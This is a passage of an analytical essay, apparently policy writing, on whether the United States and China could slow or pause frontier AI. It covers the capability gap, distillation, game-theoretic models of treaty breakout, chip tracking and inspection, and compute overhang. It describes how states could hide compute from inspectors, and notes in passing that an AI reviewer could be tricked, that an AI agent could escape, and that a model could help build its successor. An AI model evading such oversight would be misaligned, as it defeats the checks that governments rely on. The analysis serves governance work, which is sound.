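People who campaign for a pause argue that a radical proposal can be useful even if it doesn't pass, because it can widen the range of ideas that mainstream politicians will consider (the Overton window). A demand to test AI looks modest next to a demand to halt it. Political scientists call this a radical flank effect.

Leicht replies that the effect needs moderates who share the radicals' aim but prefer gentler means. In March he could not find any, because moderate Democrats rejected the whole idea of a pause. He also thinks AI differs from climate policy, where a weaker law still reduces emissions and so gives campaigners part of what they wanted. A weaker version of a global halt may be a national one, which he thinks would increase the danger.

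Later events have undercut the first of these replies. By the end of November Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, was asking Congress for pacing, and Casar had moved from a ban on superintelligence to a narrower one on self-improvement. It is less clear that the radicals caused these changes. Amodei does not include pressure from campaigners among his reasons for changing his mind. Casar's narrower ban is a better example, but he had sponsored the radical version himself, so he is hardly a moderate who was won over. Leicht's second reply is sound but limited, because a compromise need not be a smaller halt. Mandatory testing is also a compromise, and it would not drive the whole industry abroad.

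Campaigners, like MIRI, also expect that a serious accident would change the votes quickly. The attack on Hugging Face in July gives some idea of how this might work. Within about ten weeks, the heads of the largest AI companies had called for a slowdown and the president had signed a safety accord with them. By late October, according to the complaint in the California lawsuit, companies were reportedly investigating thousands of similar incidents. The attack changed what powerful people said, but the Speaker and the president opposed a law to regulate frontier AI, and nearly five months after the attack Congress had still not passed one.

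An accident that killed people might overcome their opposition. Legislators would then work quickly, probably from existing drafts, which now range from Anthropic's leaked bill to a complete ban on superintelligence. Leicht's concern about details is also most serious in a rushed vote, because limits on what companies do internally are harder to write than a ban on construction and easier to leave out.

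## What happens to the gap between leaders and followers when leaders slow

Leicht's objection to a national pause and Amodei's view of how much slowing is safe both depend mostly on how quickly followers would catch up. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that Amodei believes democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China.

A rule that slows AI development sets some developers back more than others. A leader that stops training loses all the discoveries it would have made. A foreign follower not bound by the rule can continue its own research and copy the leader's existing work, so it loses only the later discoveries it would have copied. A smaller company in the leader's country must also obey the rule and may never get the chance to catch up.

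### How far behind the followers are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first publicly available closed model to match Kimi's score on a combined index of tests, and found that Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because nobody released a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

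Averages are more reliable than a figure that depends so much on release dates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. However, public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, probably because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

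The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also give a rough idea of how far behind China is. They are weak evidence about unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a halt would begin from those private models.

China is further behind in hacking than on general measures. In a British and American study in July, Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model, scored 32.2% on hacking tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when it came out. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on hacking in *The Epoch Brief*, though they warned that some scores came from only a few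 tests.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the newer Kimi model performed about as well as a closed model from June on three simulated networks. By then, closed models had improved further. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

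How long the United States could safely slow down therefore depends on which ability matters. If the main worry is hacking, it has perhaps twice as long by the October figure as by the general scores. Bauschard similarly points out that "lead in AI" can mean different things, since one country could have the better model while the other has more robots, factories and drones.

The gap in compute is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With so much less compute, China could hardly stay within a few months of the United States if it had to discover everything itself.

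### Learning from a stronger model

Followers read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and copy their products. They can also use distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the trial and error that went into building the stronger model.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek demonstrated the benefit of learning from a larger model, using its own models. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a difficult American school mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead, without R1's examples, scored 47%.

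Sources disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese companies catch up with American ones. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In November an unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

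If a leader halted training, followers could still distill any model it kept selling, but each round would improve their models less because the leader would release nothing new to learn from. A leader can also slow distillation without slowing its own research by keeping its best models private. Anthropic's current limits on releasing frontier models may have this side effect.

### What happens if the leader stops

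Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this process. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability on a scale from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader's capability is *F* and the follower's is *B*, the follower improves each month by

*a* × *e*^(*γt*) × *φ*(*B*) + *δ*(*F* − *B*)

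Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research, which starts at speed *a* and grows with the follower's compute at rate *γ*. The factor *φ*(*B*) is the help researchers get from AI, which makes research ten times faster at the top of the scale than at the bottom. The rest is diffusion, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month and stops if the follower takes the lead.

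Gan sets *δ* at about 10.6% a month. If the leader halted and the follower did no research of its own, the gap would halve about every 6.5 months (ln 2 / 0.106), leaving 28% of it after a year and 8% after two. It would never reach zero, so when the follower draws level depends on its own research.

If that research continues at a constant speed *a*, the time the follower needs to catch a halted leader is

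*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

where *G* is the gap when the leader stops. Suppose a follower is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from diffusion. It closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months, while there is still plenty to copy. The remaining 31% takes another six months, so it needs 12 months in all. A follower that had been moving just as fast through its own research alone would need only six.

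The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, not a result of the model. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, whose members had estimated both by judgement, and calculated how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. In the full model, diffusion has to account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the real share. With the same catch-up time, the simpler formula gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

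In the model, a follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, and copied nothing, would catch up in 4.4 months. It would make the same progress faster than the leader did because it would have more compute than the leader had six months earlier.

China is probably somewhere between these cases. The main example assumes a very weak follower, whose own research is limited to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. China has received about 14% as much compute as the United States, by Bogaart and colleagues' figures. Gan assumes that research speed doubles when compute quadruples, so China's own research would run at about 37% of the American speed, compared with 13% for the follower in the example. Gan calculates catch-up times of 9.1 and 7.6 months for followers at 27% and 42% of the leader's speed, which suggests about eight months for China.

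If the lead is three months, as Raschka's index indicates, and 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the formula gives a catch-up time of six months. Scher and colleagues reached about the same figure for a Chinese company. These comparisons are rough, because national totals include chips used to serve customers and American companies may have better models that they haven't released. Still, they give little reason to rely on having a full year before the follower catches up.

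### Slowing without stopping

A leader loses much less of its advantage by slowing down than by halting. If it slows but keeps moving, the gap shrinks only until the follower, through its own research and copying, is advancing at the same speed as the leader. If the leader in the 12-month example halved its speed, its advantage would eventually settle at about 38% of its original size. But the leader would have less time to halt later, because the follower could then catch up in just under seven months.

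A leader can keep its lead indefinitely as long as it does at least as much research as the follower does by itself. This takes 0.86% of the leader's compute against the weak follower in Gan's main example, down from 50% at full speed. It would take about 7% against a follower with China's share of compute, if that follower also spends half its compute on research. A leader that adopted the AI Futures Project's proposal to cap capabilities research at 5% would keep its lead in the first case but might slowly lose it in the second.

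The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan tested two other measures proposed by the AI Futures Project, a monthly limit on risk and a rule that researchers may use only older models. With a foreign follower racing at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world rose from 80% with no slowdown to 97% under the risk limit and 87% under the older-models rule. Both measures slow the leader most when AI is nearly as capable as it will get, so a careless follower can catch up at the most dangerous point. Fixing the research share at 5%, with 25% of compute for safety research, lowered the chance to 41%. These figures all assume that the danger ends when one country reaches the top of the capability scale.

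Governments can also hold the follower back. In the model, halving diffusion, for instance through better security, would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, such as by restricting its access to chips, would lengthen it to 13.5 months. Gan does not include the drawbacks of either measure. Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, mentions that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were about to gain a decisive advantage, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before that happened. An attempt to widen the lead so that America could afford to slow down might therefore provoke a conflict.

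### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

If the leader and the follower both pause, neither loses ground as long as both comply. But the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that broke it could advance. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips during the pause, with compute doubling every six months, so a country that cheated later would start from the same capability with more compute. In the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two.

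To find out how long the countries would go on cooperating, Gan gives each outcome a value:

- 2.5 for each country if both pause
- 1.0 for each if both race
- 3.2 for a country that breaks out without the other responding in time, and 0.6 for the other country

These values come from assumptions about the chance of catastrophe (10%, 20% or 40%, depending on how many countries race), the cost of development, and how much a country would value control over the future. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so that is the most it will give up for monitoring.

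If inspectors catch the cheating country in time, both countries go back to racing and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as the value of complying. Inspectors therefore do not need to be nearly certain of detecting a breakout to deter it, but a country that tried one anyway at that detection rate would have a 68% chance of success.

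As a breakout gets faster, inspectors have less time to detect it and need more resources to keep the chance of detection at 32%. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain these inspections only while a breakout would take at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9. Inspections could still deter cheating after that, but they would require so many resources that each country would rather race.

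The date changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart after detecting a breakout | 10.9 |
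| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would gain 55% of the control after a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and copies nothing | Never worthwhile |
| AI takes 36 months at full speed to go from 0 to 1 on the scale, instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Monitoring costs and compute growth moved the date most among the inputs that Gan varied one at a time in an online supplement. Gan chose the monitoring cost as an illustration, and writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. There is some evidence on compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, which is slower than Gan assumes for the total. Slower growth would let the pause last longer, while China's larger share of compute has the opposite effect. Cooperation ends in month 8.0 and month 2.5 for the two followers closest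 to China's estimated strength.

The result also depends on how dangerous the countries think a race would be. When Gan used the much higher catastrophe risks from the model of AI progress, the leader initially preferred to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart was not believable and no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. Cooperation worked only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less deadly. When Gan lowered the risk of full-speed development from 75% to 25%, cooperation was worth so little that it ended almost immediately.

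Another important assumption is that overtaking the paused leader is enough to win. If the leader paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated from the first day, the follower would pass it, but the leader would still reach the top of the scale first after restarting. So the breakout matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for a cyberattack.

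Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The broader claim that a frozen gap gives less protection as chips accumulate depends on fewer assumptions. It holds as long as the follower does some research of its own and both sides' compute keeps growing. This matters for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. A five-year pause would probably need cheaper monitoring, an earlier restart date or a limit on new chips, as well as some way for each country to check the other. Even when cooperating would benefit both countries, they will race if each expects the other to, much as in Carlsmith's stag hunt.

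### Is slowing down a gift to China?

President Trump objects that a slowdown would let China catch up. In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, published two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump says that the United States is ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Speaker Johnson and the moderate Democrats who attacked the data-centre moratorium made much the same argument.

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of both. China already leads in open-weight models. Users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model family, three billion times in six months. Leavy believes that tests before release and a power to withdraw dangerous models would stop American companies from competing, because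 nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

He is right about open-weight models if the rules cover all of them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The effect of Amodei's proposed law would depend on whether Congress considered a company like Amazon, whose Ergo model is about six months behind, close enough to the frontier to be covered.

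The argument about superintelligence is strongest against a long national halt. On the estimates above, American companies might lose their lead within six months to a year, then be behind for as long as the halt continued. Amodei's outline is less risky, but even a 90-day wait before using each new model for research is about as long as the public lead on Raschka's index. The lead would shrink by less than 90 days, because the previous model could continue the research and China would have less to copy. But if the wait applied to every generation, the losses could add up.

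An agreement that bound both countries would answer the objection as long as both complied. A slowdown that ended automatically when the lead became too short would also limit the damage, if American officials could measure the lead well enough. The tests disagree with one another, which suggests that officials' estimates could easily be wrong by several months.

### Or a way to keep others behind?

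China's government objected to the September calls for pacing, describing them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had just written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, so Beijing understandably doubted that his plan was only about safety.

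The reported statements do not explain how a slowdown would hold China back, but Gan's model suggests two ways. America can pause for longer if it restricts China's access to chips and methods, so the same policy serves both safety and containment. Under a mutual pause, China would also have to remain behind for as long as it complied. The less control China expected to have after a race, the less it would gain from a pause. In Gan's example, cooperation ends in month 2.9 if the leader's expected share of control rises from 50% to 60%. The complaint therefore fits a treaty that preserves America's lead, or a pause that America makes possible by tightening export controls. It fits less well when American companies slow down alone while China remains free to continue.

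In the United States, critics accuse the leading companies of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Axios reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, used the term for Amodei's November plan. Karpf made a similar charge in September, from a very different political position. He argues that Amodei favours only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to run the tests and audits Anthropic already runs. Karpf points instead to Lina Khan's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

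Whether Amodei's plan would protect the leading companies depends on its details. A start-up far behind the frontier would be exempt, and a speed limit on the leaders would help it catch up. Once it came close, it would have to pay for auditors and wait for approval. These burdens would be harder on a new company than on Anthropic or Google because they do not shrink much with a company's size. Rules that allow every company the same percentage of its compute for research also favour the largest companies, since 5% of a huge data centre is far more than 5% of a small one. An agreement among the leaders to delay new models would be the clearest case of capture if they could also decide who was allowed to compete with them.

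The most rigid limits would stop latecomers from catching up, including poorer countries that have never had a frontier developer. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep using existing models, many of which took more compute to train than it would allow for new ones. A country without such a model could not train one, and would depend on foreign suppliers or on models that others had already published. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any, and India refused to sign because it considered this discriminatory.

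For many uses, however, latecomers do not need a frontier model. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language. A limit on frontier training would barely affect this work. A ban on publishing open-weight models could harm it much more, because such projects often depend on models that anyone can download, adapt and run without permission.

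## Whether the United States and China could agree and check each other

A mutual pause works only while both countries keep to it, and neither government would take the other's word that it had stopped. An agreement would have to state what developers may not do, let each country check the other, allow for changes as technology improves, and settle what happens to a country that cheats. Most proposals build these terms around compute. The main reason, according to the United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), is that nobody can develop frontier AI without compute. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count.

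### A ceiling on training

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, designed what they call a Compute Pause Button, a set of controls to stop anyone from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. Their ceiling is 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The controls are of three kinds:

- Chips would refuse to exceed a set number of operations, stop working unless the owner renewed a licence, or exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips.
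- A registry would follow each chip from the factory to its owner, and sellers would check the identity of anyone buying or renting large amounts of compute.
- Governments would restrict exports and cap the number of advanced chips that factories make.

The paper compares the system to taxation. Employers withhold tax from wages before workers can spend it, and auditors later look for people who evaded the rules. Limits built into chips would work like withholding, and inspections would work like audits. The paper acknowledges that the changes to chips in particular are not ready to use.

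They prefer a limit on compute to a limit on dangerous abilities because tests cannot reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. But better methods would let developers train increasingly capable models under a fixed compute limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore lower the limit whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute. Regulators would need the authority to do this quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act. Two rival governments would find it much harder, because a lower limit might hurt one of them more and either could refuse. Even people who want a limit disagree widely about where the danger begins. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than the draft treaty does.

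### Counting chips and following sales

Checking would start with each country declaring how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that this could begin immediately because it needs only permission to enter, not new technology. Inspectors would notice if chips left a declared site, but the inspections would not reveal chips that a country had never declared.

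Many AI chips could be unaccounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Public information links 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

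Satellites could find the missing chips mainly by their cooling equipment, so the more chips there are in one place, the easier they would be to find. The last column of this table is based on an assumed speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100.

| H100s at the site | Visible from outside | Can satellites find it? | Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on such a small building | Usually, if nobody hides it | 12 days |
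| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Rarely | 4 months |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | No | 3 years |

An image-recognition program found every data centre in its test that used more than 10 megawatts, about the power needed for 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records could help, but a steady 10-megawatt load might also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if a government concealed it. They base the 10,000 figure on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

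New chips are much easier to track. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. As a last resort, governments could stop production. If the tracking worked, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

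Governments already do some chip tracking through export controls, but not well enough to rely on. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Tracking would also miss the less powerful chips in ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that these are a poor substitute, because delays and memory limits greatly reduce the combined power of small chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether anyone could use such chips to break an agreement.

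### Inside the data centres

An agreement that let people keep using existing models would need a way to tell inference from training. The most practical method is for inspectors to allow only slow connections between groups of chips. During training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a few chips can answer a user's question largely on their own. A data centre with slow connections can therefore serve customers but can hardly train a large model. *Article VII*, MIRI's commentary on that part of the draft treaty, notes that this holds for the algorithms of 2025. Better ways of training over slow connections would weaken the method, which is one reason the treaty would restrict research on them.

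Slow cables would not stop a finished model from helping to build its successor. To catch that, inspectors would have to read some of the model's output or trust another AI system to read it.

If inspectors had any doubt about the instrument readings, they could order a shutdown, which is easy to confirm. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fallback reliable because all the chips are in a few buildings where an operator can cut the power. It would be a drastic way to resolve an ambiguous reading, since customers would also lose their service.

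Inspectors would need to audit permitted training runs. The developer would hand over a record of its data, code and intermediate results, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run on chips they trusted. If their results did not match the record, the developer had done something other than what it declared. This audit would catch false declarations but not secret runs. It would also miss a forbidden new method that the developer declared openly, unless someone examined the code. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an AI reviewer could examine the code and report only violations, so that foreign inspectors never saw it. Both countries would then have to be sure that nobody had tricked or corrupted the reviewer.

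These audits exist only as prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system for repeating computations, which covers one rack of Nvidia chips. Another start-up, Lucid Computing, is testing devices against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the failures. IFP has recommended that the US government's AI standards centre help lead a consortium that would develop the technology and build a fully verifiable data centre. Nobody has yet shown that two hostile governments would accept the same equipment.

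### Research that needs few chips

Counting chips does little to stop research on better methods. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Some of the most valuable methods give their full benefit only in large training runs, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to confirm what it had found, but it might already have the idea by then.

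The alternative is to monitor the researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier of AI, and proposes offering them rewards, asylum for their families, and secure channels for reporting secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower can expose a project too small for satellites to detect, but a small, carefully chosen military team might have nobody willing to report it. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know about such projects.

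No whistleblower programme exists for an AI treaty. For one to work, China and the United States would both have to let their citizens tell foreign inspectors about secret government work without punishment. Inspectors would also need the power to follow up a report. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

### Plan A, step by step

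The most detailed account of how these methods might work together is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story in which the American government makes wise choices and China acts in its own interest. In the story, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
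| 2029 | The two countries agree, declare their chips and stop all new training while they negotiate the detailed rules |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes in jointly audited data centres, under a ceiling on capabilities that rises at the same rate for both countries |
| 2035 | Development stops when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and these systems work on alignment |
| 2040 | Development of superintelligence resumes, if researchers have solved alignment |

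Each country would have to show the other where its chips were and what it was doing with those used for research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described the arrangement to Lawfare in August. Data centres that serve customers would remain private but have slow internal connections. Research and training would take place in separate centres, with auditors from both countries and perhaps from others such as Singapore and Switzerland. Developers would publish their training methods so that outside scientists could also look for dangerous work. They would not publish the trained parameters of frontier models, because a secret project could use them.

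The plan assumes that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group estimates a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. By Epoch AI's count, 1.5% of China's chips is about 17,000. A satellite could probably find them in a single data centre, but not if they were spread across 170. The number of chips would be higher by 2029. The 98.5% figure is also optimistic compared with what Koopmanschap and Barten could trace, though they had only public information, and treaty inspectors would have the manufacturers' sales records.

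Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of another interview with Kokotajlo, puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the later cost at 0.1–1% of each new data centre, which is cheap by the industry's standards. Losing its lead would matter more to the United States than the expense, since Chinese companies could read everything American ones discovered.

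Under the plan, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other country's forces could easily reach them. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to keep its rival from seizing them. This is meant to stop the two from resuming the race with far more compute than they had when they signed. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to this, and Kokotajlo says the plan could go ahead without it, at greater risk.

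The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Even if it did, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens before the agreement with China, but he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that much of China's progress depends on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too, though probably not enough to stop it from closing the gap.

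### What governments did in 2026

China's hostility to the September calls for pacing was aimed mostly at Amodei's proposals for containing China. In his essay, he asked Washington to stop China from getting advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The commerce and foreign ministries criticised the essay, and the state-run Global Times dismissed it. But the foreign ministry also said that all parties should work together on AI, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

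Chinese leaders have shown some interest in AI rules of their own. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI among developing countries, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security wrote that the country should speed up its system for managing AI security risks. Neither statement mentions limiting training or admitting foreign inspectors. Xi also presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI, which would be hard to reconcile with Plan A's advice to keep frontier models' parameters private.

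Xi and Trump planned to discuss AI governance at a meeting on 24 September, and the two countries' steps that month included a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline could prevent one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. It resembles the early stages that Scher and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't let either country check what the other is training.

The wider agreements that autumn were no stricter. The Next Web reported that on 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Al Jazeera reported that two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on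 countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Even if they met that deadline, they would have to negotiate what inspectors could see, and the equipment for the harder checks might not be ready.

China might have good reasons to accept a deal like Plan A. Plan A predicts that China will be losing the race by 2029, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Letting Chinese companies catch up would also answer Beijing's complaint that pacing is a way to keep China behind. But it would make the deal much harder to sell in Washington, where Trump and the Speaker of the House both cite the American lead as a reason not to slow down. Plan A also predicts strong opposition from the leading American companies.

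### Secrets, havens and better methods

Alexander describes the agreement as "trustless", meaning it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, calls this a category error. The two governments would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. He adds that monitoring can reveal violations but cannot give a country a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or prospects change.

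He is right that the two countries would still need some trust, but an agreement needs only enough checking to make cheating not worth the risk. His point about disputes is more serious. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that if one country dislikes an experiment in the other, the two will "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Either country could therefore continue its experiment while they argue.

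Supporters have two answers to the worry that inspectors would steal secrets. Plan A would make developers publish their research methods, leaving little to steal. Technical researchers would rather build instruments that confirm compliance without revealing anything else. Publication could begin sooner, but it would give those methods to any secret project. The instruments would protect America's lead, which might make them more acceptable in Washington and less so in Beijing. Neither approach fully protects military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that is otherwise optimistic about checking AI agreements, expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for AI in weapons.

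A country that refused to join could become a haven for developers, as Leicht fears. Such a haven is less likely than a tax haven, because frontier training needs huge numbers of new chips and the agreement's members would control almost all the factories that make them. Plan A would also offer other countries data centres, access to the models and a share of the profits. However, a country that refused could keep the chips it already had, and researchers can move abroad more easily than data centres can. The controls also depend on China joining, since it has its own chipmakers.

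Better training methods are the most serious problem. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about three years to train it, which gives inspectors and whistleblowers some time to find the site. If training methods became a hundred times more efficient, the same site would need 12 days. If efficiency tripled each year, it would improve a hundredfold in a little over four years, which is less than the time between Plan A's agreement and its pause.

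The plan includes measures to slow this kind of research, but some readers think they are far too weak. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would eventually publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict advanced knowledge to people with security clearances and have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo replied that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if enough people supported them.

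Another participant pointed out a flaw in the secrecy plan. If only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it on a few hidden chips without the other's knowledge. Inspections could not then enforce the agreement, which would depend on each government refraining because it feared the AI itself.

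## Whether a pause buys safety or a faster restart

An agreement to pause that held for years could still cause harm when it ended. Some opponents expect the overhang, the chips and methods left unused during the pause, to do more harm than the pause had prevented. Whether they are right depends largely on how much researchers would learn about safety in that time, which nobody has measured.

### How an overhang builds up

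Suppose governments forbid developers for one year to train anything more capable than today's models. Factories keep delivering chips, so by the end developers have about two and a half times as much compute. Researchers keep testing ideas on small models and find methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result. The first big training run after the ban can achieve what would have taken 7.5 times the compute developers had when the ban began.

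Without the ban, developers would have used those chips and methods as they arrived, in a series of slightly better models. After a ban, the whole advance might come in a single model. Developers would be no further ahead than if they had never stopped, but nobody would have had the chance to find faults in the intermediate models. Nora Belrose considers that loss decisive because she thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps. When progress is gradual, she argues, researchers can use well-tested models from one generation to help control the next.

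Governments could lift a ban in stages to spread out the jump. Belrose replies that the amount of compute developers could legally use would still grow faster than without a pause. She also doubts that politicians would stick to a careful schedule once the issue became partisan.

PauseAI wants development to resume only once developers can build AI safely, but this works only if governments control when the pause ends. A treaty could collapse, or a new president could cancel a national ban, before the safety work was finished. Even the AI Futures Project, which wants an international pause, warns that compute left unused under an agreement could lead to extremely fast progress afterwards.

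### Chips and methods

The size of the overhang depends on what a pause covers.

| What the pause stops | Chips | Methods |
|---|---|---|
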